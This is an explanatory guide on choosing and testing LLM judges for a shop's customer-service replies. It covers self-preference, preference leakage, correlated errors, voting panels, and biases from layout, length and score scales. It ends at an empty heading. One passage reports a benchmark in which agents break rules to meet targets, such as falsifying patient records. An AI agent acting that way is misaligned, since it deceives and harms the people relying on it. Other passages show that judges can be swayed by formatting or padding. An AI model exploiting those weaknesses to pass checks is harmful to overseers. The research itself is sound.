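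In the same researchers' experiments with written instructions, judges showed clearly stronger self-preference when they compared two answers than when they checked one answer against criteria. This supports the shop's design of grading one reply at a time. A criterion like "the refund period matches the policy" is also safer than "the reply is reassuring", but it doesn't guarantee a fair verdict.

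### Judges that show no bias, or the opposite

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VirtualCrime*, looked for self-preference and found none. In their simulation, one model plays a criminal and another judges how likely each action is to succeed. Four judges rated the same 374 turns by eight models. For each judge and player, the researchers calculated how far the judge rated the player above that judge's own average, then compared this with the same figure for the other judges. This removes the effects of the judge's general leniency and the player's ability.

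The difference was −0.8 percentage points for the one judge that also appeared as a player. It ranged from −6.5 to +5.1 for judges and players from unrelated companies, so −0.8 is unremarkable. In a separate part of the study, two models rated how sophisticated the crimes were, and neither rated its own runs higher than the other did.

This is weak evidence that self-preference is rare, since so few judges graded their own answers. But the result is plausible for this kind of task, because the judge checks a short action against a detailed description of the simulated world, which leaves little room for style to influence the verdict.

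Some judges are biased against their own answers. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest negative bias of the twenty judges. It picked its own answer in 19.3% of equal pairs, compared with 42.2% for designated answers written by other models. Claude might really undervalue its own answers, or its judgments of which answers are equally good might differ from those of GPT-5 and Gemini. Raw score gaps are even harder to interpret. Some judges in Chae and colleagues' story-list experiment scored their own lists up to 0.90 points lower than other models' lists, but their own lists may have been worse.

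The direction of a judge's bias can also change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly favoured itself on programming tests, but its ratio on HealthBench was 0.93, which is indistinguishable from 1. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 1.34 on programming tests and 0.71 on HealthBench. The HealthBench reference partly hides self-preference, because both models had a vote in it, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal. A developer therefore can't use the bias measured on one task to correct a judge's scores on another.

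### Are stronger models less biased?

Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models favour their own answers less. In their experiment, the DBG score, a measure of this bias, fell from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 2.1 for the 14B version. But the smallest model was guessing, and the score shrinks when a model's answers are much better than its competitor's. The drop mainly reflects larger models' more accurate judging.

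When their own answers were wrong, however, stronger models showed more harmful self-preference, Chen, Wei and colleagues found. The trend remains under Roytburg and colleagues' control. On MMLU, Qwen's excess rises with each increase in model size. Llama's goes from −12.6 points for the 3B model to 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B, and Gemma's from −5.9 to 0.9. The trend is less regular on programming tasks.

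A larger model also has fewer wrong answers of its own to favour. Multiplying the last two columns of the Qwen table gives about 5 extra wrong choices for the 3B model and between 9 and 11 for each of the others. From 7B upwards, the greater bias and the smaller number of mistakes roughly cancel out.

Comparing models from different companies, Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote some of the best answers and had almost no bias, while LongCat also wrote good answers and had the most bias. In the medical rankings, the two GPT models had the largest rank bias, though their answers came second and fourth. A model that writes better answers is therefore not necessarily a fairer judge.

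Having the judge reason more doesn't reliably reduce self-preference either. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned at length before their verdict. But Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with the control in place, and the Qwen models tended to become more biased. Pombal and colleagues saw no benefit from greater reasoning effort on written instructions.

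### A test for the shop's judge

To combine the best parts of these designs, the shop needs bad replies from the judge's own model, equally bad replies from an unrelated model, and a second judge unrelated to both models.

1. Choose one criterion that ordinary code or a quick human check can settle, such as whether the refund period matches the policy.
2. Have both models reply to the same real complaints, and keep the complaints for which both replies fail that criterion. If possible, match the mistake as well, so that both promise two days where the policy allows ten.
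3. Run the judge on each reply separately, with exactly the prompt it will use for customers and without scores or names. Do this several times per reply.
4. Run the second judge in the same way, to find out whether one model's mistakes are simply harder to spot.

The test needs mistakes the model made itself, so planted errors won't work. Complaints that involve an exception to the usual policy should produce enough of these mistakes.

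Suppose these are the shares of bad replies that each judge lets through:

| | Bad replies from the judge's own model | Bad replies from the unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's judge | 30% | 15% |
| The second judge | 20% | 15% |

The shop's judge passes 15 points more of its own model's bad replies. But the second judge also passes 5 points more of them, so those replies are probably a little more convincing. The estimate of the bias is

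(30 − 15) − (20 − 15) = 10 percentage points.

With 120 bad replies from each model, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points, so this result could be due to chance. With 500 from each, the margin falls to about 7 points. These figures treat all verdicts as independent. A more accurate method is to resample whole complaints, with all their replies and verdicts, and recalculate the estimate each time.

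The shop should count the result as self-preference if the whole interval lies above zero. An interval from −4 to +24 means the test was too small, and doesn't show that the judge is fair. If the whole interval lies below zero, the judge grades its own model more harshly, and the shop should repeat the comparison with good replies to see whether the judge is sending too many of them to staff.

Whether the bias matters depends on how often the generator makes mistakes and how serious they are. If 50 of every 1,000 replies are bad, and the bias raises the share of bad replies that pass by 10 percentage points, 5 more bad replies reach customers. The shop might accept that if the mistake is a wrong refund date, but probably not if the reply gives away another customer's address.

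## Choosing the judge: a different model family or a panel

If the test shows that the shop's judge lets through too many of its own model's bad replies, the obvious remedy is a different judge. The shop has four options:

| Judge | What it removes | What can remain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's model in a new context | The influence of the conversation in which the model wrote the reply | Self-preference and the model's own false beliefs | One short call |
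| A sibling (another model from the same family) | A preference for exactly its own output | A preference for the family's answers, and many shared mistakes | Little, and a small sibling may even be cheaper |
| A model from another developer | Much of the preference for the family's answers | Mistakes that models from different companies share | A second supplier, which also receives the customers' messages |
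| Several judges that vote | The quirks of any one judge | Mistakes that most of the judges share | Several calls per reply |

### A sibling still favours the family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges favour answers from their own model family when no judge grades its own output. Judges from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from all four, with each pair shown in both orders.

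Awuni and colleagues compared the support each family's answers got from their own family's judge with the support they got from the other three judges. Each judge's preferences alone would have been misleading, as would a simple count of wins. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, which made the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge not at all. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families gained about 7.6 percentage points from a related judge. Gemma gained 8.4 points and Llama 3.4.

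Adding human verdicts to the analysis didn't reduce the effect, although the two human graders agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs. The effect shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge. This is consistent with judges favoring familiar text but doesn't prove it, because something else could make the text both more predictable and more likely to be favored.

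### How a judge's taste reaches another company's model

Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models trained on data from the judge or a related model. Suppose the shop trained a small open model on 30,000 replies written by GPT-4o and now wants GPT-4o to judge it. The two models come from different companies, but GPT-4o could still favour the small model because it learned to write from GPT-4o's replies.

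Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call the model that learns from such data the student. The model that wrote the data, here called the teacher, can be related to the judge in three ways:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer built it by further training of the other or trained it on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

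In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from versions that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, so that earlier training on other models' answers wouldn't interfere. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained models against each other on two sets of open-ended questions.

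For two teachers i and j, let W(i, j) be the win rate that i's student gets from judge j. The excess for i's student is

excess(i) = (W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i), where A(i) = (W(i, i) + W(i, j)) / 2,

and the preference leakage score is the average of excess(i) and excess(j). If each student wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher judges, A is 50% and the score is 12/50, or 24%.

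That is about what happened with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The researchers then repeated the test with more distant relations:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

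In the inheritance tests, a trained Mistral student wrote the training data for a new Mistral model, which showed the judge's preferences almost as strongly as the student had. A developer who buys the second model would have no reason to suspect a link to the judge. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so a team can rule out this kind of link only for models it has trained itself.

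Leakage isn't inevitable. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as teachers, the scores were −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students. But judges can be biased even when the score is near zero. If both judges unfairly favored the same student and gave it 60%, neither would exceed the average, and the score would be zero.

The training method also matters. The score was only 5.2% when the students learned from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when they just saw a few of the teachers' answers in the prompt.

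The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, so asking a judge whether a text looks familiar won't reveal the problem. A small classifier trained to identify the student was right 82.4% of the time, so the texts did carry traces of the teacher, and style seems to be an important one. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

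Li, Sun and colleagues also tried remedies on comparisons that people had labelled. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related student model's answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without a remedy, 18.3 with a prompt against bias and 18.7 after paraphrasing. Adjusting the scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. The shop can more easily avoid the problem by not using its generator's teacher as the judge.

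### Different companies, same mistakes

Choosing a judge from a different model family helps reduce bias toward the generator's style, but it helps much less with errors of fact or reasoning. A judge from an unrelated company may not favor the generator's style and still accept a false claim that refunds take two days.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same wrong answer in 60% of such cases on average. If the models picked among the three wrong options at random, they would match a third of the time. This baseline is a little too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the overlap still matters to someone who wants a second opinion.

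Sharing a developer raised the agreement by only 2.2 percentage points on this set, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with a rise of about 5.5 points. Some pairs of apparently unrelated models gave nearly identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

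When one model judged others by using its own answers as the answer key, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate tended to be larger for models from the judge's own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

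CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and they pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their final choices.

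Nine judges then decided, without an answer key, whether other models' free-text answers were correct. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't establish the cause.

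Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. So although a strong judge catches more errors, the ones it misses are more likely to be those a strong generator makes.

### What a majority of three gains

Voting works well when judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (all three are right 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 38.4%). If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, so the two extra calls add cost without improving accuracy.

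Real judges fall somewhere in between. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used a formula that accounts for this. It assumes that some items are harder than others, so that all the judges are more likely to fail on them. Let p be each judge's accuracy and ρ the correlation between two judges' errors. For three judges, the formula reduces to

majority accuracy = 3A − 2B,

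where A = p² + ρp(1 − p), B = A × (ps + 2)/(s + 2), and s = 1/ρ − 1.

A and B are the chances that two particular judges, or all three, are right. For p = 0.8, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Majority accuracy | Gain over one judge (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 9.6 |
| 0.2 | 85.1% | 5.1 |
| 0.4 | 82.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 80.5% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 80.0% | 0 |

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for judges from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is roughly

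effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

where k is the number of judges. For this panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Ten human labels per item were worth 5.8 votes by the same method.

Using judges from different model families hardly helped. Errors correlated only slightly more within families than between them, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike. People often disagreed about the items, but ambiguity alone doesn't explain the shared errors, because the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

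Asking the same judge repeatedly is even less useful. Yang, Hou and Yang found correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 when they asked one model for several votes on a difficult set of comparisons. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), where judges predicted which version of a web page or product would win a test with real users, 16 votes from one judge were worth about two independent votes. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes. Unanimous approval from the shop's judges is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges were wrong 9.1% of the time when they were unanimous.

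### Why the best judge often beats the panel

In Kohli's experiment, the panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On three other sets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries that took their judges' median score on seven sets of graded material, and found no set on which a jury was clearly more accurate than its best judge.

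Correlated errors are only part of the reason a panel may barely improve on its best judge. Unequal accuracy also limits the gain. Suppose three judges have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right 90.2% of the time, almost the same as the best judge alone. If their errors were substantially correlated, the majority vote would be less accurate than the best judge.

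A medical example shows both the limit and the appeal of a panel. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, checked how chatbots respond to people with symptoms of psychosis. Two people applied seven yes-or-no criteria to 64 responses, such as whether the response validated a delusion, and settled their disagreements. Three models that hadn't written any of the responses then applied the same criteria. The table gives their agreement with the human verdicts as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

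| Grader | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |
| Majority of the three | 0.74 |
| One human grader against the other, before discussion | 0.80 |

The difference between 0.75 and 0.74 is far too small to be meaningful with 64 responses, so the jury needed three times as many calls as Gemini alone for no measurable benefit. But it did much better than Kimi, which someone choosing a single judge without testing might have picked. A panel therefore mainly protects people who don't know which judge is best from choosing a bad one. The shop needs human labels to check its judge anyway, and it can use the same labels to choose one.

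### Leaving a judge out when its own model is graded

Benchmarks that rank many models can't easily avoid using some of those models as judges. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents break rules to meet performance targets, for example by falsifying patient records to fill a clinical trial. Four judges rated each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counted as misconduct. All four judges were among the twelve models tested, so the researchers left out each judge's rating of its own runs and took the median of the other three.

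Including the self-ratings would have changed the verdict on 6 of 318 runs (1.9%) and left the ranking of the models unchanged. The judges may still have rated themselves unfairly. A single biased vote could rarely decide the outcome, because a median resists one extreme value and at least three of the four judges agreed about misconduct in 96.5% of all runs. The shop has only one judge, so no other votes can offset its bias. When a panel already exists, leaving out self-ratings requires nothing extra, and readers don't have to wonder whether they affected the results.

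A panel that excludes the generator can still include other models from its family. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four families with panels in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates, and 18.5% of the outcomes changed. Not all of these changes are due to favouritism, because changing the panel also changes its other weaknesses. But they are a good reason to report which models were judges and whether the winner depends on them.

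### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Another way to use several judges is to correct each one towards the group. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models compare each other's answers and calculated chess-style ratings from the results. A small neural network then learned, without human labels, to adjust the ratings so that the ten judges agreed more. Its input included how closely each answer resembled the judge's own answer to the same question, which can be a sign of self-preference.

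On 100 new questions, the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. This mostly helped weak judges. The plain average of all ten judges' original ratings had a higher correlation, 0.89, so anyone who already has ratings from ten judges might as well average them. All these correlations are rough because only ten models were rated.

Judges can also agree more with each other while becoming less accurate. When the researchers removed the information about the judge's own answers, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, well below its starting value.

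Such a correction can make a good judge less accurate. In the simplified model that Zhang and colleagues use to motivate their method, each judge moves part of the way to the group average. Suppose judge A has no error and judges B and C both rate an answer 3 points too high. The average error is 2 points. If all three judges move halfway towards the average, A's error rises from 0 to 1, while B's and C's fall from 3 to 2.5, so the total error is still 6 points. The method reduces total error when judges err in opposite directions, but the researchers acknowledge that it spreads a bias that most of the judges share.

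### The judge that a tool picks by default

In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation toolkit, the model under evaluation grades its own answers if the developer doesn't specify a grader, according to the institute's *Model Grading*. A developer can prevent this by setting the grader role to "required", which makes Inspect report an error when no grader is specified.

The documentation of Promptfoo, another popular testing tool, describes its default judge in two ways. According to one page, the software chooses a judge based on the credentials it finds, so two colleagues with different accounts could get different judges for the same test. The page on rubrics names GPT-5 as the default, next to an example in which GPT-5 is also the model being tested. Microsoft's *Grader*, which documents a similar tool, names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the default judge, but its sample configuration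 uses GPT-5.5 as both agent and judge.

A judge that is not independent of the generator may be harmless when the rubric has clear factual answers, but it is a problem when the developer believes the judge is independent. The developer should name the judge in the settings and store that name with every verdict.

### A rule for the shop

The shop can choose its judge as follows:

1. Shortlist three strong models, at least two of them from developers other than the generator's. If the shop trained its generator on another model's replies, that model and its siblings count as relatives.
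2. Give each candidate the same prompt, with the refund policy in it, and the same few hundred replies that people have already labelled. The bad ones should be the generator's own mistakes.
3. Choose the judge that lets the fewest bad replies through without holding back more good ones than the staff can check. If two candidates do about equally well, take the one that is less closely related to the generator.

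The third step puts accuracy before independence. If 50 of 1,000 replies are bad, a related judge that passes 30% of the bad ones lets 15 through. An unrelated but weaker judge that passes 40% of them lets 20 through, even if it is unbiased.

A second judge is useful only if it catches bad replies that the first one misses, which the shop can check on the labelled replies. If it does, the shop should send a reply only when both judges pass it. A majority vote would need a third judge and would still send replies that one judge had failed. Suppose each judge passes 30% of bad replies and fails 10% of good ones, and their errors correlate at 0.4. Both judges then pass 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 17.4% of the bad replies, so about 9 of the 50 reach customers instead of 15, but staff have to check about 146 good replies instead of 95. Whether that is worth it depends on how serious the mistakes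 are.

*JuryProbe* (2026) checks a factual claim against evidence instead of counting the panel's votes when the panel's approval carries a high risk of shared error. For the kettle reply, the evidence is the line in the policy about ten days, and ordinary code could compare it with the two days in the reply.

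## Writing the grading prompt: order, length, layout and scale

A reply's length, headings and bullet points can change its grade, even when the judge is accurate and can't see the self-score or the author's name. The form of the grading prompt, including the order in which it lists the score levels, can also change the grade. None of this affects whether the refund date is right.

### Layout

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured the effect of layout with 50 answers that each existed in two versions. One version used headings, bullet points and bold type, and the other put the same content in plain prose. Five judges compared the versions in both orders. A fair judge would call every pair a tie, so the bias is

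share of verdicts for the formatted version − share for the plain version.

Soumik measured length bias the same way, using short answers and versions almost three times as long that added filler but no new facts.

| Judge | Bias towards formatting | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
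| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make a text easier to read, so some preference for it might be justified. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers, and picked the formatted one 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73 to 97%. Two people are a very small sample, but that can't explain a gap as large as the one for the Gemini models. The bias was strongest on mathematics and factual questions and weakest on creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred plain prose.

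Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University found a similar effect in *Auditing the Judge*. They looked for features that might have swayed the judges in cases where judges and people disagreed. They then rewrote answers on which the two had agreed, to see whether the verdict would change. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its choices when the researchers recast answers as comprehensive lists. The mean reversal rate was 28.6% for lists, 15.4% for a professional tone and 7.9% for a narrative structure.

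The 39.4% probably overstates the effect of layout alone. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o changed 7.5% of its choices when asked again, and a comprehensive list may also look more complete than the original. The researchers estimated the effect of each feature by regression and subtracted it, which corrected about 31.8% of the shifts.

### Why findings on length conflict

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no relation between answer length and verdict, with a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges tested. But GPT-4o changed 36.6% of its verdicts when the Microsoft and Yonsei researchers altered the length of answers. When Yang, Hou and Yang added harmless padding text, the small Qwen3 1.7B changed 54.7% of its verdicts and the stronger MiniMax models changed about 13%.

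These results can all be true, because a correlation and an experiment measure different things. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between existing answers with the verdict. Those answers also differed in quality, which decides most verdicts. The experiments changed the length and tried to keep the content the same.

Suppose that a judge compares 100 pairs of answers. In 90 of them one answer is clearly better, and the judge always picks it. The better answer is the longer one in 42 of these 90. In the other 10 pairs the answers are equally good, and the judge picks the longer one 8 times. The longer answer wins 50 of the 100 comparisons, so being longer has no correlation with winning. But the judge still prefers the longer answer by 8 to 2 when both are equally good.

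The experiments count changed verdicts, which doesn't show whether the judge rewarded or punished the extra length. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), lengthening the better of two answers changed 10 to 19 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for five judges from 2026, but only 4 and 7 for two judges from 2024. Many of these changes presumably went against the longer answer, since a judge usually prefers the better answer before it is lengthened. Ruling against it may be reasonable if the extra words are filler.

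Judges can also favour longer answers when the extra length is useful. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the five judges preferred the complete version 88 to 100% of the time.

The experiments are more relevant to the shop, which wants to know whether padding a reply would change its grade. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding from their result that length bias is solved. But all these studies compared pairs of answers, so the effect on a single reply's score could be larger or smaller.

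### Which remedies helped

Soumik compared nine grading procedures, including a plain prompt. The main test measured how often the judges agreed with people on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. With the rubric, the judge scored five criteria in one call. To grade in both orders, the judge saw each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and the software recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. The combined procedure used the rubric, step-by-step analysis and both orders.

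| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Both orders | Step-by-step analysis | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

Testing four remedies on five judges gives 20 comparisons with the plain prompt. Even if no remedy worked, about one of the 20 would look significant at the usual 5% level. Soumik therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. Three gains remained significant after correction in the main analysis: the combined procedure for Claude and Gemini Flash, and step-by-step analysis for Claude. Only the two gains from the combined procedure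 remained significant in a simpler paired test. The rubric alone didn't significantly help any judge.

Grading in both orders is the standard remedy for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Soumik measured a bias of at most 0.04 by showing the judges two identical answers. But identical answers are easy to recognise as a tie, and a judge can be sensitive to order without favouring one position on average. On the MT-Bench pairs, swapping the answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties from 12 to 54, so roughly one verdict in ten depended on the order. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in Yang, Hou and Yang's study, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the answers.

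Recording disagreements as ties is a good rule only if ties are plausible. People rated 24% of the MT-Bench pairs as ties. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs in which one answer is always better, the same rule lowered agreement by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points for three judges, and these losses remained after the correction. Step-by-step analysis raised Claude's agreement on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

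A remedy can reduce one bias and increase another. Step-by-step analysis lowered Claude's formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49, but moved GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to +0.26. No remedy reduced length bias in every judge.

### The order and labels of the score levels

When a judge grades one reply at a time, there are no answers to swap, but the prompt still has to list the score levels in some order. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the answers fixed and changed the prompt. Their standard prompt listed the levels from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. The table shows how many scores changed on 2,780 answers that people had also graded:

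| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Levels in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters A to E instead of numbers | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer with full marks added | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Some scores would have changed even if the prompt had not. When Kim, Kim and colleagues (*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, 2026) ran an unchanged prompt twice on answers from the same benchmark, GPT-4o-mini gave a different score about 6% of the time.

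A changed score isn't necessarily worse. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.567 with the standard prompt and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the four changes to order or labels. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional formats such as letters or a descending order, but these small differences don't support a general rule, and Roman numerals slightly helped GPT-4o but hurt Qwen3 32B.

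The advice on reference answers has better support. Adding a reference answer with full marks gave some of the highest correlations with human scores. When the reference answer had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give the new answer a similar score. This looks like anchoring, which the shop can avoid by using only a reference answer that deserves full marks.

Kim, Kim and colleagues also reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst level. They converted the results back by subtracting each score from 6. To separate the effect of the reversal from random variation, they calculated

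excess disagreement = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary and a reversed run.

For GPT-4o-mini on news summaries, this was about 25 percentage points (90.1% − 65.2%), compared with only about 4 for GPT-5.4. Six of the seven judges were least affected when checking whether a summary's facts matched the article, and more affected when judging coherence or relevance. The shop's question about the refund period is a factual check.

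Averaging an ordinary and a reversed score improved agreement with the correct labels in 17 of 21 combinations of judge and benchmark, and the improvement was clear in nine of those. It also doubles the number of calls. Part of the gain probably doesn't come from the reversal, because averaging any two scores breaks some ties.

### Is 0 to 5 the best scale?

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models grade the same 150 items on three scales. They compared the students' average scores with the models' using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale.

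The advantage of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is too small to matter much. The weaker result for 0 to 10 may come partly from the students, who agreed with each other least on that scale, while the models agreed with each other most. The best scale also depended on the task, with 0 to 10 doing best on the 25 items from MT-Bench. A scale from 0 to 5 is a reasonable default for grading something like tone, but this study doesn't show that changing an existing scale would make a judge more accurate.

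### A weak prompt and a repaired one

The shop's first attempt at a grading prompt might look like this:

> Rate this customer service reply from 1 to 10. Consider accuracy, our refund policy, tone and completeness. Good replies are detailed and well organised. Give the score first, then explain it.
>
> Reply: [reply]

The prompt mentions the refund policy but doesn't include it. It combines four criteria in one number, explicitly rewards length and layout, and doesn't define what a 6 or an 8 means. It also has the judge choose a score before looking for evidence, so the explanation can only defend that score.

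A repaired prompt asks one question:

> Refund policy: [policy]
>
> Customer's message: [message]
>
> Order record: [record]
>
> Reply to check: [reply]
>
> Question: Does the refund period in the reply match the policy?
>
> 1. Quote the words in the reply that state a refund period, or write "none".
> 2. Quote the part of the policy that applies to this order.
> 3. Answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". Answer "yes" if the periods match or the reply states none. Answer "cannot tell" if the policy and the order record do not settle the question.

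For the kettle reply, the judge should quote the reply's promise of two days and the policy's figure of ten, then answer "no". The shop's software sends the reply to a human agent if the answer is "no" or "cannot tell". Without the "cannot tell" option, the judge would have to guess whenever the order record lacked a necessary date. The shop should track how often the judge answers "cannot tell", because if it does so often, it saves the staff little work.

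The judge scores tone in a separate call, on a scale from 0 to 5 with a description of each level. If the shop compares two drafts, it should have the judge compare them in both orders and let a person decide when the verdicts disagree.

These repairs don't all have the same support:

| Repair | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One criterion per call | Measured: separate calls halved halo in Sunkavalli's test on student essays |
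| Analysis before the verdict | Measured, but the clear gains were for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Quotations as evidence | Partly measured: Tapwal and colleagues' stricter procedure, which included quotations, made verdicts more stable |
| "Cannot tell" | Custom: none of these experiments isolated its effect |
| Both orders for pairs | Measured, with gains on MT-Bench and losses on LLMBar |
| Reference answer with full marks | Measured: among the highest correlations with human scores |
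| Scale from 0 to 5 | Weak: a small advantage on 150 items |

Google also recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion, as Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports.

The repaired prompt doesn't tell the judge to ignore length and layout. Soumik suggests an instruction to disregard formatting but didn't test one, and warnings to ignore earlier scores didn't work reliably. The shop could add such an instruction, but it might not work.

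The shop can measure the effect of form. For 100 stored replies, it makes one version with bullet points and one with padding, and a person checks that the facts haven't changed. The judge then grades each original twice and each new version once. If the two verdicts on the original match for 96 replies, but the verdict on the bullet-point version matches the original's for only 85, layout accounts for about 11 changed verdicts in 100. If most of those changes turn a "no" into a "yes", the software can strip the formatting before the factual check and keep it for the check on tone.

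## Checking the judge against human graders and correcting its scores

Adding bullet points or padding to a reply shows whether its form changes the judge's verdict, but not which verdict is right. To learn that, the shop needs people to grade some of the same replies. Comparing their grades with the judge's also shows how often the judge passes bad replies and fails good ones, and the shop can use those rates to correct the judge's overall pass rate.

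### Collecting the human labels

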